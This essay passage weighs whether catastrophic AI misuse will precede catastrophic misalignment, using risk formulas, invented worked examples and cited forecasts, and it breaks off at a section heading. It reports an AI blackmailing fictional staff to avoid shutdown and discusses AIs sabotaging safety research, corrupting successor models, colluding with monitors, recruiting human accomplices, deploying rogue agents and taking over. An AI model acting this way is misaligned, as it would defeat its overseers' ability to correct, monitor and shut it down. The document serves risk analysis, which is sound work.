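# Does catastrophic AI misuse come before catastrophic AI misalignment?

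## The claim that misuse comes first

Research on catastrophic risk from AI deals mostly with two dangers. One is misuse, in which people may use an AI system to do enormous damage, for instance by making a weapon they could not have made unaided. The other is misalignment, in which an AI system may do the damage itself by pursuing aims that nobody meant it to have, and in the extreme case take control of the world away from people. Many AI safety researchers believe that the danger from malicious people arrives earlier, while AI is still much weaker than later systems will be, and that the danger from misalignment is larger once it arrives.

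Governments and AI companies have limited money and staff, so the claim that misuse comes first seems to imply that they should deal with misuse before misalignment. Whether it does depends on what "first" means, and people have used the word in several ways.

### Terms

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do damage or seize power. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a hacker who attacks critical infrastructure with an AI system's help. Its definition is a little narrower because it requires the user to act against the developer's intent, which leaves out a government or company that builds a system in order to seize power with it.

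Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend and would not approve. In Shah and colleagues' example, a system gives confident answers that it knows are wrong but that pass its human overseers' checks. They distinguish this from mistakes, such as an AI agent running a power grid that burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. They acknowledge that real cases can mix the categories. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of the developer's computers.

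The claim that misuse comes first has to be about catastrophes, because small misalignments already turn up in tests. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, describes an experiment in which the company's model Claude learned that it was going to be shut down and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch.

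The worst of these catastrophes is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over the world against the will of humans. Amodei pictures it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which millions of copies of one model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, divide software, hacking, weapons research and statecraft among themselves and become able to impose their will on everyone else. Loss of control is a broader term that covers any case in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them. A swarm of AI agents that spread across the internet and resisted removal would count, even if it never governed anything.

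Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with other available tools, such as search engines and textbooks. If one in ten novices can complete a laboratory procedure using the internet, and three in ten can when they also have a chatbot, the chatbot has tripled the success rate. Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements pointed to uplift in several areas relevant to biological weapons, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". This ratio is hard to interpret without the starting likelihood, which could be so low that success would remain very unlikely even if it tripled.

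A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. A developer might set one at the point where a model could guide someone with a general science degree, but no biology degree, through the whole process of producing a biological weapon. Shah and colleagues explain that, in practice, the developer ties the threshold to a score on tests of dangerous abilities, forecasts when its models will reach that score, and prepares the safeguards in time. A model can cross a threshold years before anyone is harmed, or without anyone ever being harmed.

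### Statements of the claim, 2023 to 2026

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, presented to the US Senate on 25 July 2023, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI into three groups by date. The short-term risks were bias, breaches of privacy and misinformation, which were already present or imminent. In the medium term, two to three years away, AI might become good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, especially in biology. In the long term, for which he gave no date, people might struggle to control increasingly autonomous systems, which might at the extreme threaten humanity as a whole.

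The "two to three years" came from extrapolation. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts, studying whether AI could supply the difficult steps in causing biological harm that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. The systems of mid-2023 could supply some of them, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from the pace of progress. By his figures, the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training algorithms was doubling every year. Multiplied together, these give roughly a six- to twentyfold increase a year. On that trend, he saw a substantial risk that systems two or three years later could fill in all the missing pieces, unless developers added safeguards. He described the biology results only coarsely, for security reasons, so readers of the testimony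 could not check the extrapolation. He offered no extrapolation for the long-term group.

Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on the medium term, which he called the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", as Bloomberg News reported in *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). He did so partly because he saw work on nearer risks as practice for later ones. Even so, he wanted immediate tests of whether autonomous systems could escape control. He listed misuse among the long-term risks as well as the nearer ones, writing that highly autonomous systems could "be misused or simply make catastrophic mistakes".

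The researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, stated the claim concisely in the discussion under his August 2023 post *A list of core AI safety problems*. The post lists thirteen problems, each with a proposed solution, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) uses the list to sort the field's research agendas. A reader commented that AI is a multi-purpose tool, like a hammer, and that the harm people do with it has nothing to do with alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Davidad replied that he cared about avoiding catastrophe by whatever route, and that in practice people have to sort out misuse sooner, "because catastrophic misuses become viable at a lower tech level than catastrophic accidents".

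"Accidents" here includes misalignment. The reply gives no argument for the order, but the usual one is that an AI needs less ability to help an attacker than to overpower everyone. It also gives no dates. davidad ordered the two dangers by level of technology, an important difference from Amodei, who had ordered them by year.

*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* also argues that misuse comes first, because AI spreads quickly. It says each new system starts with one research group and soon reaches everyone, as image generators did, so many people will have very capable systems before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* is more guarded, saying that many of the most dangerous capabilities "might" come before AI that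 transforms society as a whole.

Amodei's version of the claim has changed since 2023. His January 2026 essay lists autonomy as the first worry, ahead of misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power. The essay imagines the whole "country of geniuses" appearing at once, around 2027, so every danger in the thought experiment arrives at the same time, and the order of the list doesn't show which he expects first.

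In June, Amodei gave a sequence in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from his own company, had shown the risk to cybersecurity to be real and present, that biological risks "may soon follow", and that serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind". Misuse still comes before autonomy risks in this sequence, but cyberattack now comes before biology. In 2023, biology was his chief concern, and cyberattack was one of several fields where he suspected similar trouble.

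Amodei's forecast window for biological risk ran from July 2025 to July 2026, and near its end he was still writing about that risk as something to come. The forecast was closer than this suggests, because it concerned what AI could do without safeguards, and by January 2026 he believed that models were probably getting close to that level. His timeline for autonomy risks has changed more, from an undated long term to just behind biology. In 2023 he wanted national security risks such as biological misuse to have "top priority in testing", but in June 2026 he asked for mandatory outside testing of cyber risk, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research together.

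By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He also warned that within six to twelve months, or between March and September 2027, AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Give Safety Measures* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* describes these agents as "rogue", which makes this a loss of control, though still well short of an AI takeover. In his June essay, he had dated biological risk only as "soon". These are one executive's forecasts, and he has a company to run and a legislative proposal to promote. But they no longer support the comfortable interval between the two dangers that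 his 2023 views suggested.

### Three claims that people run together

Davidad's sentence joins two claims with "because". The threshold claim is about what becomes possible at which level of technology, and the priority claim is about what people should work on. People often add a third, the peak claim, which is that misuse is worst in the early years and misalignment then becomes the main danger.

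The threshold claim is that the weakest AI system malicious people could use to cause a catastrophe is weaker than the weakest system that could cause one by itself. This could be true even if no such attack ever takes place. Amodei, who fears biological attack more than any other destructive misuse, would bet against one happening as soon as it becomes widely possible. The people most inclined to mass killing may lack the patience for a project that takes several months. He worries about what happens over some years, across millions of people.

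Whether misuse comes first may also depend on which misalignment threshold is used. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two. The first is the level of capability at which it becomes plausible, meaning more than 5% likely, that a model is badly misaligned without anyone having made it so. The second is the level at which the overall risk of an outcome as bad as takeover passes 3% if nobody takes focused countermeasures. The essay predicts that AI will reach the first substantially before the second, though with less confidence if models go on reasoning in text that people can read. Catastrophic misuse could easily fall between the two, in which case it would come first only by the second threshold.

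The peak claim is that the two risks are at their worst at different times. It does not follow from the threshold claim. For misuse to peak early, something has to reduce it again, such as better defences, but more capable AI is also more useful to people who want to misuse it. The risk from misuse could start first and then rise alongside the risk from misalignment for as long as AI improves. It could even outlast the risk from misalignment, because an obedient system also obeys people who intend harm. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that fully aligned AGI would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise that risk.

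Even if both of those claims hold, the claim that misuse deserves attention first needs more support. Suppose misuse becomes dangerous in two years and good safeguards take one year to build, while misalignment becomes dangerous in five years and takes ten to solve. Work on misalignment would then finish five years too late even if it started today, although misalignment becomes dangerous after misuse does.

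The size of a catastrophe matters as well as its timing. Suppose that in a given year misuse has a 2% chance of killing a million people, and misalignment has a 0.01% chance of killing all eight billion. Misuse is two hundred times as likely, but its expected toll is 20,000 deaths, compared with 800,000 for misalignment. Misalignment therefore becomes the greater risk much earlier for someone who compares expected harm than for someone who compares probabilities. Misuse might still deserve the first effort, for example because the work is easier or the lessons carry over, but those reasons don't follow from misuse coming first.

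Finally, an order by capability is not yet an order by date. If the misalignment threshold lies some distance above the misuse threshold, the number of years between them is that distance divided by the speed of progress. A gap of three years at one speed is a gap of one year at triple the speed, and four months at nine times the speed. Shah and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They assume that AI ability will not make large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research that go into it, but they set no limit on how fast it may rise by the calendar, and they think it plausible that AI which automates research will leave people very little time to react. (All this treats capability as a single scale, which is a simplification. A model can be excellent at biology and poor at working alone for a week.)

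Delays after a threshold can even reverse the order of the disasters. A malicious outsider first has to get hold of a dangerous model by stealing it, defeating its safeguards, or waiting for an equally capable open-weight model, which anybody can download. The attack itself may then take months of physical work. A misaligned model doesn't have to gain access, because it is already running on its developer's computers. Suppose models cross the misuse threshold at the start of 2027 and the misalignment threshold a year later. If attackers need two and a half years to get access and act, and a misaligned system needs six months, the catastrophe from misalignment comes in mid-2028 and the one from misuse in mid-2029.

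## Why helping an attacker should take less ability than taking over

The argument that misuse comes first is that an AI should need less ability to help a person attack others than to take over. The person does most of the work in an attack, while an AI trying to take over has to do everything itself, against people who want to stop it.

### The missing piece

People who want to cause mass deaths already have much of what they need. Some have the patience to work at a plan for months. They can buy, carry and use equipment, and they know their own city and can tell when a neighbour is getting suspicious. Most of them lack expertise. An AI system that supplies it could make a hopeless plan workable, even if the same system would fail if it had to carry out the plan alone.

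In his January 2026 essay, Amodei argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that one person rarely has both. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. He names exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who apparently carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. Amodei fears that AI will give a virologist's ability to the "disturbed loner" who has the motive. He compares the help to technical support, with a model guiding an average person through a long process and sorting out whatever goes wrong.

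The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and determination, and in 1995 it killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, but its biological weapons failed. According to *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how AI could lower the cost of mass destruction, the group grew the organisms it had acquired but lacked the expertise to tell dangerous strains from harmless ones. A competent adviser might have spotted the mistake, though Aum might still have failed for another reason.

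An example with invented numbers shows how much one missing ability can matter. Suppose an attack requires intent, persistence, physical work, local knowledge and expertise, and fails if any one is missing. An attacker has a 90% chance of managing each requirement except expertise, where the chance is 0.1%, so the whole plan has about a 0.07% chance of success. If an AI system raises the chance on expertise to 10%, the plan's chance rises a hundredfold, to about 6.6%. An AI system that had to manage all five requirements itself, with a 10% chance at each, would succeed one time in 100,000. It would need about a 58% chance at each to match the attacker who has AI help.

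AI help does much less for an attacker with two weaknesses. If the attacker is also clumsy, with a 1% chance of managing the physical work, the plan has about a 0.07% chance of success even with the AI's help, the same as the handier attacker had without it.

### What a takeover requires

In a takeover, the AI has no human partner to make up for its weaknesses. It needs its own motive, and it has to stick to a plan, get control of money, computers and physical equipment, and deal with governments and armies that will resist once they notice. It then has to keep its power over the world, whereas an attacker's weapon only has to work once and the attacker doesn't have to survive using it.

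*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a six-premise argument that building AI agents much more intelligent than people will end in existential catastrophe. A later essay by Carlsmith lists the conditions an AI must meet before it would seek power in this way. It must act on plans, stick to them, and understand the world well enough to see routes to power. It must also care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from extra computers, but it doesn't have time to hack into them.

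Finally, going rogue has to look better to the AI than its best alternative. That depends on the chance of success, how bad failure would be, and what the AI is unwilling to do to succeed. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions on planning and motives, but he is much less sure about the incentives. If an AI could take over easily and by many routes, even a slight preference for having power might be enough. A weaker AI has to consider the risk of getting caught. More ability therefore makes a takeover attempt both more likely to succeed and more attractive to the AI.

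Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, looked at an even more extreme outcome with two colleagues. They asked whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that an AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems
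- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- a way to keep going once there were no people to maintain it

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity: a hostile aim, physical control, a way to get people's help or evade them, and the ability to keep running without people. An AI trying to take over would still need the first three, but it could keep people alive to work for it. A chatbot can help a terrorist without having any of the four.

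*AI and Cheap Weapons* gives a similar ordering. It argues that even human-level AI help could let non-state groups acquire weapons of mass destruction, and it treats general superintelligence as a separate, far more powerful level. The comparison is less clear for people who want to use AI to seize power. They can supply the motive, and perhaps an army or a company, but they face much of the same opposition as an AI trying to take over.

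### The argument from numbers

There may be many attackers, and only one of them has to succeed. If N people each have a probability p of carrying out a successful attack in a given year, and they act independently, the chance of at least one success that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to N × p when the result is small. With 50,000 such people and a probability of one in a million each, the chance is about 5% a year and 39% over ten years. This is why Amodei takes little comfort from how rare the motive is, writing that "it only has to materialize once".

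AI can increase both the number of people able to attempt an attack and each attacker's chance of success. Amodei warned the Senate in 2023 that AI could "greatly widen the range of actors" capable of a large biological attack. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describes one way to study the effect, which is to take past catastrophes and ask how much more likely similar events would become if AI advice enabled more people to cause them.

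The same calculation doesn't work for misaligned AI. Only a few developers train the most capable models, and a million copies of one model are not a million independent chances, because they share the same training and may all be trustworthy or all be untrustworthy. Attackers aren't fully independent either, because a safeguard that stops one may stop most of them.

### The two risks as products

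Writing each risk as a product shows which part of it each argument supports. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as the frequency with which a harmful chain of events begins, times the probability that the chain runs to its end, times the harm. For misuse, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year, because AI could affect the two separately. With a chance of attempting in place of a count of attempts, the formula is:

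**Misuse risk = attackers × chance of attempt × chance of success with AI help × harm**

*Attackers* are the people or groups who want to cause a catastrophe and can get hold of a capable AI system. The *chance of attempt* is the probability that one of them tries in a given year. The *chance of success with AI help* is the probability that an attempt causes a catastrophe despite safeguards and police. *Harm* is the average number of deaths when an attempt succeeds. The missing-piece argument is about the chance of success, and the argument from numbers is mainly about how many attackers there are.

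Researchers have used more detailed versions. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models lone attackers who might start an epidemic. He multiplies the number of people with a given education by the share who could make a virus, the share the authorities would fail to stop, the share who would try, the chance that the virus spreads, and the deaths that would follow. In his main comparison, AI help changes only the share who could make a virus and the share who would try. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies Murray and colleagues' four factors to nine kinds of cyberattack. In its tentative estimates, AI increases the risk in seven of the nine. All four factors contribute, and none is the main one.

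The formula for misalignment also has four factors:

**Misalignment risk = chance of misalignment × opportunity × chance of success × harm**

The *chance of misalignment* is the probability that a leading model has aims that would lead it to work against its developers. *Opportunity* is the probability that, in a given year, such a model has enough freedom and access to make a serious attempt to take power, and makes one. The *chance of success* is the probability that the attempt ends in a takeover rather than in the model being caught and shut down. *Harm* is the loss if the takeover happens.

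These factors roughly follow the later premises of the argument from power-seeking, which Thorstad labels Alignment Difficulty, Power Seeking, Disempowerment and Catastrophe in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. His earlier premises concern whether anyone could build such systems and would have reason to.

Misalignment and dangerous ability should be treated as separate factors because either can occur without the other. One model can obediently help a terrorist, while another can break rules without being able to do much damage, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out. Misalignment becomes catastrophic only when combined with opportunity and ability, whereas misuse can become catastrophic even when the model does exactly what its user asks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes chemical,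 biological, radiological and nuclear risk as a direct path from a capable model to harm, with a human acting deliberately.

The misuse formula is easier to fill in. Murray and colleagues estimate the risk before AI from historical rates and case studies, then estimate what AI adds. Loss of control has no earlier rate to start from. In a small check of their method, the researchers asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. He objected to all three. This was only one expert, but it is hard to imagine the same check for takeover, because nobody has the experience to tell which numbers are wrong.

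### Why misalignment risk rises with capability

The formulas don't yet explain why misalignment should become the larger danger. In a Redwood Research essay, Ryan Greenblatt gives three reasons why misalignment risks increase, and each involves an increase in a different factor in the misalignment formula.

More capable AIs are more likely to be egregiously misaligned, meaning they strategically deceive their developers and work against them. Greenblatt is mainly concerned about opaque reasoning, which a model does internally rather than in words that people can check. A model that is good at this can plan a deception without writing it down, so developers are less likely to notice the deception and train it away. He also expects future abilities to come increasingly from training on long tasks, which he thinks makes misalignment more likely.

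Companies also give more capable AIs more freedom and access. A company gains little by letting a poor programmer, human or AI, run its servers unsupervised. Once AIs are good enough, running them autonomously and at huge scale becomes very productive, and human checks slow the work down. The opportunity factor therefore rises even if nobody becomes careless.

More capable AIs are better at gaining power, which Greenblatt divides into several abilities. An AI might quietly weaken computer security or spoil safety research while still doing its assigned job. It might escape its developer's control, which takes more skill if the developer has good defences. The step that most separates misalignment from misuse comes after escape, when the AI "still faces the challenging problem of takeover" because it has to outcompete humanity.

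Misalignment risk can rise very quickly because it is the product of three factors. If each rises tenfold, the risk rises a thousandfold. The factors in the misuse formula can also rise together, but the misalignment factors start much closer to zero, so they have further to rise. Greenblatt expects the steepest rise around the point where AIs can replace large parts of human intellectual work. His rough guesses at the risk are a hundred times higher for AIs that fully automate AI research than for AIs that triple its pace.

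### A worked example

The table applies both formulas to invented numbers for three levels of AI capability. It assumes that no new safeguards appear between the levels, and it counts a takeover as killing all eight billion people. The chances of attempt, opportunity and catastrophe are per year.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | | | |
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
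| Chance of attempt | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Chance of success with AI help | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Harm (deaths) | 1 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.1% | 2% | 6% |
| Expected deaths per year | 1,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| **Misalignment** | | | |
| Chance of misalignment | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Opportunity | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of success | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Harm (deaths) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion |
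| Chance of catastrophe | about 0% | 0.0005% | 2% |
| Expected deaths per year | about 1 | 40,000 | 160 million |

Suppose a government treats either danger as urgent once its chance of causing a catastrophe reaches 1% a year. Misuse exceeds that threshold at level 2, and misalignment only at level 3. But at level 2, misalignment already has twice the expected deaths of misuse, although it is 4,000 times less likely to cause a catastrophe. So misalignment becomes the greater risk by level 2 when measured by expected deaths, but only after level 3 when measured by probability.

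The early crossover, at level 2, is fragile because it depends on a 0.1% chance of successful takeover. Nobody could tell that figure apart from 0.01%, which would put misuse ahead again, as would counting a takeover as a tenth as bad. By level 3, misalignment has more than a thousand times the expected deaths of misuse, so neither change would alter the result.

Changing a single factor can also reverse which danger reaches 1% first. Suppose attackers are much less inclined to act, and each has a 0.1% chance of making an attempt in a given year at every level. The thousand attackers then make one attempt a year between them. The yearly chance of a catastrophe from misuse is 0.01% at level 1, 0.1% at level 2 and 0.2% at level 3, while the chance from misalignment still reaches 1% at level 3.

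Amodei says the best objection to his fears about biological weapons is doubt that people would really try to use them. He replies that motives can change, and that ideologically driven terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, will put in a great deal of time and effort. The missing-piece argument can't settle whether people would try. In the altered example, a level 2 model still helps an attacker just as much, so catastrophic misuse still becomes possible at a lower level of ability than takeover. Whether misuse also becomes the first serious risk depends on how many people want to do it and how hard they try.

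### From capability to calendar time

The levels in the table have no dates, and the time between them depends on how fast AI progresses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) illustrates how AI progress could bring either a long period of catastrophic risk or sudden existential risk. It uses "catastrophic" for harms on the scale of about a tenth of the world's population, from which humanity could recover, and "existential" for harms from which it never could.

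Progress may also speed up between the two thresholds. An AI that can advise an attacker may also be able to help with AI research, and Karnofsky lists both abilities among the warning signs that should trigger strong precautions. Suppose moving from level 2 to level 3 would take two years at the present pace. If AI help lets research run at twice the present speed for the first half and eight times the present speed for the second, the first half would take six months and the second six weeks, for a total of seven and a half months.

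A shorter gap also leaves less time for a misuse disaster to happen before misalignment becomes serious. At the table's level 2 rate of 2% a year, the chance of a disaster is about 4% over two years, but a little over 1% over seven and a half months. With the shorter gap, someone who needed a year of physical work to prepare an attack with a level 2 model would still be preparing when level 3 models arrived.

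## Theoretical reasons to doubt the order

People who argue that misuse will come first compare an AI that advises an attacker with an AI that takes over the world. Many possible disasters fall between these extremes. An attacker might give an AI agent orders and leave it to carry them out. A misaligned AI might hire people, or quietly damage something years before anyone gets hurt.

### Giving orders to an agent

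In a short talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) proposed that researchers stop dividing AI risks into misuse and misalignment. People were still using AIs as tools, he said, but once AIs become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to do something by itself. An agent that attacks a power grid on a terrorist's orders will then look identical in many ways to one that attacks the grid for its own reasons, "except for the very first bit".

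Ngo's argument was about how to classify threats, but it also affects their order. An agent that can overthrow a government on a general's orders is also able to do so without them. Misuse of this kind requires no less AI capability than misalignment does, because the human contributes only the instruction.

He supported this with pairs of similar technical problems. Developers need to monitor users' requests and models' behaviour, and they can use much of the same infrastructure for both. A model that behaves well until it switches to a different aim is hard to detect, as is a backdoor (a trigger somebody has hidden in a model), because in each case a rare input completely changes the model's behaviour. Ngo also compared jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, with hidden messages that one AI might send to make another misbehave. The main difference is that jailbreaks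 usually come from humans.

Ngo thinks the attacker's identity matters more to governments than whether the attacker is human. The risk of terrorists using biological weapons is a reason to restrict open-weight models. But most of the worst biological weapons probably come from states, which will have capable AI even if no one releases open-weight models, so releasing them might help defenders more than attackers. Similarly, a misaligned AI on a single server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that has spread throughout a major military. Ngo would replace the categories of misuse and misalignment with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately. Outsiders often wouldn't need to know whether the humans or the AIs were in charge.

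The best reply comes from Shah and colleagues, who separate the two risks by which actor has bad intent, because the defences differ. To stop malicious people, a developer can secure the model's weights, vet users and train the model to refuse. Securing the weights and vetting users do nothing about a misaligned model, which is already inside those defences. For misalignment, they propose better oversight during training and, in case that fails, treating the model as an untrusted insider. Even monitoring, one of Ngo's examples of overlap, works differently in the two cases. A second copy of the model can read the conversation and flag a malicious user, but if the model itself is misaligned, the copy may collude with it.

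The "first bit" also affects timing. A person can supply a bad motive as soon as a capable agent is released, while an agent has to develop one in training, which may never happen. But the person may wait months for access that a misaligned agent inside the company already has. For attacks that people delegate entirely to agents, neither advantage clearly outweighs the other.

Ngo's argument doesn't apply to a novice who takes advice from a chatbot, because the chatbot needs no autonomy. The order of misuse before misalignment still holds for that kind of attack, but it mostly doesn't hold for plots in which the AI does all the work.

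### An AI with a human accomplice

The missing-piece argument, that a person with a motive may lack only expertise, also applies to a misaligned AI. An AI with the expertise may lack only a person to act on its instructions. If it can guide a novice through making a weapon, it could also do so for its own purposes.

Risk researchers often leave out this possibility. Chin, for example, ties such weapons to human misuse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, groups weapons development, manipulation, cyberattack and self-copying into one category of dangerous capabilities. Under its definition, these capabilities may cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned AI or system failure. This suggests a single threshold for misuse and misalignment.

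To act in the physical world, a misaligned AI would need human help or generally capable robots as well as knowledge, according to The Sociable's report on RAND's extinction study. Without such robots, it would have to find someone who would help willingly, for money, or because they had been deceived.

The easiest helper for the AI to recruit is someone who already wants the same attack. The AI only has to find such a person without its developer noticing, and a model that talks with millions of people may come across one without looking. To pay someone, the AI needs money it can spend unobserved and a worker who won't report it. To deceive someone, it has to keep a false story consistent for as long as the work takes. A person who doesn't know the purpose of the work also can't use their own judgement when something goes wrong.

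In the earlier example with invented numbers, an attacker with AI help had about a 6.6% chance of success. If a misaligned AI has a 5% chance of finding and winning over such a person before anyone notices, its plan has about a 0.33% chance of success, one-twentieth of the attacker's.

A misaligned AI also needs a reason to attempt mass killing. Mass killing doesn't bring an AI power by itself, and it could be self-defeating in a way that it isn't for a terrorist. An essay from the research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed the people who run power grids and make chips would destroy the system that sustains it. The AI couldn't be confident of replacing them until it had tested that it could do all their work.

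This is a good argument against an AI attempting extinction, but a catastrophe can fall far short of that. Vermeer points out in Scientific American that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI might also want a smaller disaster for leverage. In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and physical resources. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, finds this story less realistic than scenarios of gradual change because it relies more on a sudden jump in ability (*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Windows on Theory, 2026).

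The shared-threshold objection therefore shortens the gap between catastrophic misuse and catastrophic misalignment but doesn't eliminate it. A misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe without being capable of takeover, but it would need a motive, an accomplice and secrecy as well as the expertise that would make it useful to an attacker. The gap is smallest when the accomplice is willing. Shah and colleagues would treat this as a mixed case and use the defences against both misuse and misalignment. Investigators who found only the human would record the attack as misuse, and might never learn that a misaligned AI was involved.

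### The date of the cause and the date of the damage

A catastrophe can become unavoidable long before it happens. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that the date that matters is "the point of no return", when people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much. He gives three examples of how this could happen before any AI is in charge:

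- One group has a superhuman AI safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and other groups are about to build and release their own.
- Weaker AIs have spread through the economy and make so much money that slowing down is politically impossible, although safety research is falling behind.
- AI persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

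In the last example, AI is very capable only at persuasion, and the factions with the most money and data have the best tools. People may have used those tools deliberately, so misuse, or something close to it, could make a later takeover by misaligned AI impossible to prevent.

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) describes a much longer delay. Bob runs a struggling business and can save it with an AI that plans its strategy. He suspects that if everyone does this, such AIs will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys one anyway. Eventually the AIs devote all the resources in the universe to keeping 21st-century businesses thriving. Grace argues that this outcome required both misuse by Bob and a misaligned AI. Calling Bob's choice misuse stretches the word, because he doesn't want the damage and just cares more about his business. But she is right that the disaster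 has no single culprit, and the decisions that led to it were made centuries earlier.

A misaligned AI could also set a later catastrophe in motion. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, a company uses each AI agent to help build and align the next, until a badly misaligned Agent 4 secretly makes sure that Agent 5 is even more misaligned. An AI doing safety research could have a similar effect by designing tests that a misaligned successor would pass. Neither AI has to be able to overpower anyone, because it can sabotage work that people have already given it and leave the takeover to a more capable successor. Starting a takeover may therefore require much less capability than completing one.

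Misuse can have an early cause too. Once a developer releases an open-weight model that could guide an attacker, nobody can withdraw it, even if the attack is two years away. A fair comparison has to date both dangers by their causes or both by their damage. Suppose a model corrupts its successor in mid-2027, leading to a takeover in 2032, and an open-weight model released in early 2028 leads to an attack in early 2030. The attack comes about two years before the takeover, but its cause comes about six months after the takeover's cause. Anyone deciding in 2026 what to work on should compare the causes.

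Barak argues that the *AI 2027* scenario would probably come with some warning. He can't rule it out, but he thinks that the misalignment of current models is "bounded". A model may cheat on a task, interpret it too narrowly, or break common-sense rules to finish it, but it generally doesn't pretend to do the task while pursuing an unrelated goal. He argues that an inability to plan doesn't explain this, since the OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry had a chain of reasoning that took up 125 pages even in summary.

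If Barak is right, developers can use AIs to monitor one another, because two models with different instructions won't collude to pursue a hidden goal of their own. The monitor can even be stronger than the model it watches, and adding more monitors improves the odds of catching a failure. None of this would help if all the monitors were colluding, so Barak wants developers to look for scheming throughout training, to have a chance of catching it before a model is good at hiding it.

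The absence of visible scheming is only moderate evidence against it, because a model that schemes well would leave few signs of it. Barak accepts that tests for scheming will get harder as models become stronger and more aware of their situation. METR, an organisation that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. Such a deployment would be far short of a takeover, and having a motive is different from acting on it. But an early cause of a catastrophe would look like this kind of small, unnoticed start.

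Bounded misalignment could also become serious without scheming. Barak pictures AI research by AIs as a continuous process in which misalignment either grows or shrinks, because staying exactly level would take an unlikely balance. If misalignment grew by 20% with each generation of models, it would be about six times as high after ten generations, and if it shrank by 20% each time, it would fall to about a tenth. The difference would be small after a single generation, so a developer without a good measure of misalignment could easily miss it. Barak is optimistic that investment and good execution can make misalignment shrink without new discoveries, though he says this remains to be seen.

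The early-cause objection doesn't change which catastrophe people would see first, but it adds another reason, besides the time that solutions take, why that order can't settle what to work on first. The objection can't establish that the cause of a misalignment catastrophe will come first. Kokotajlo allows that people may lose influence gradually over several years, which would leave no single date to compare. People could also find and retrain a corrupted model for some time after the corruption, so even a very early cause might leave years to act.

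### How alignment can make misuse easier

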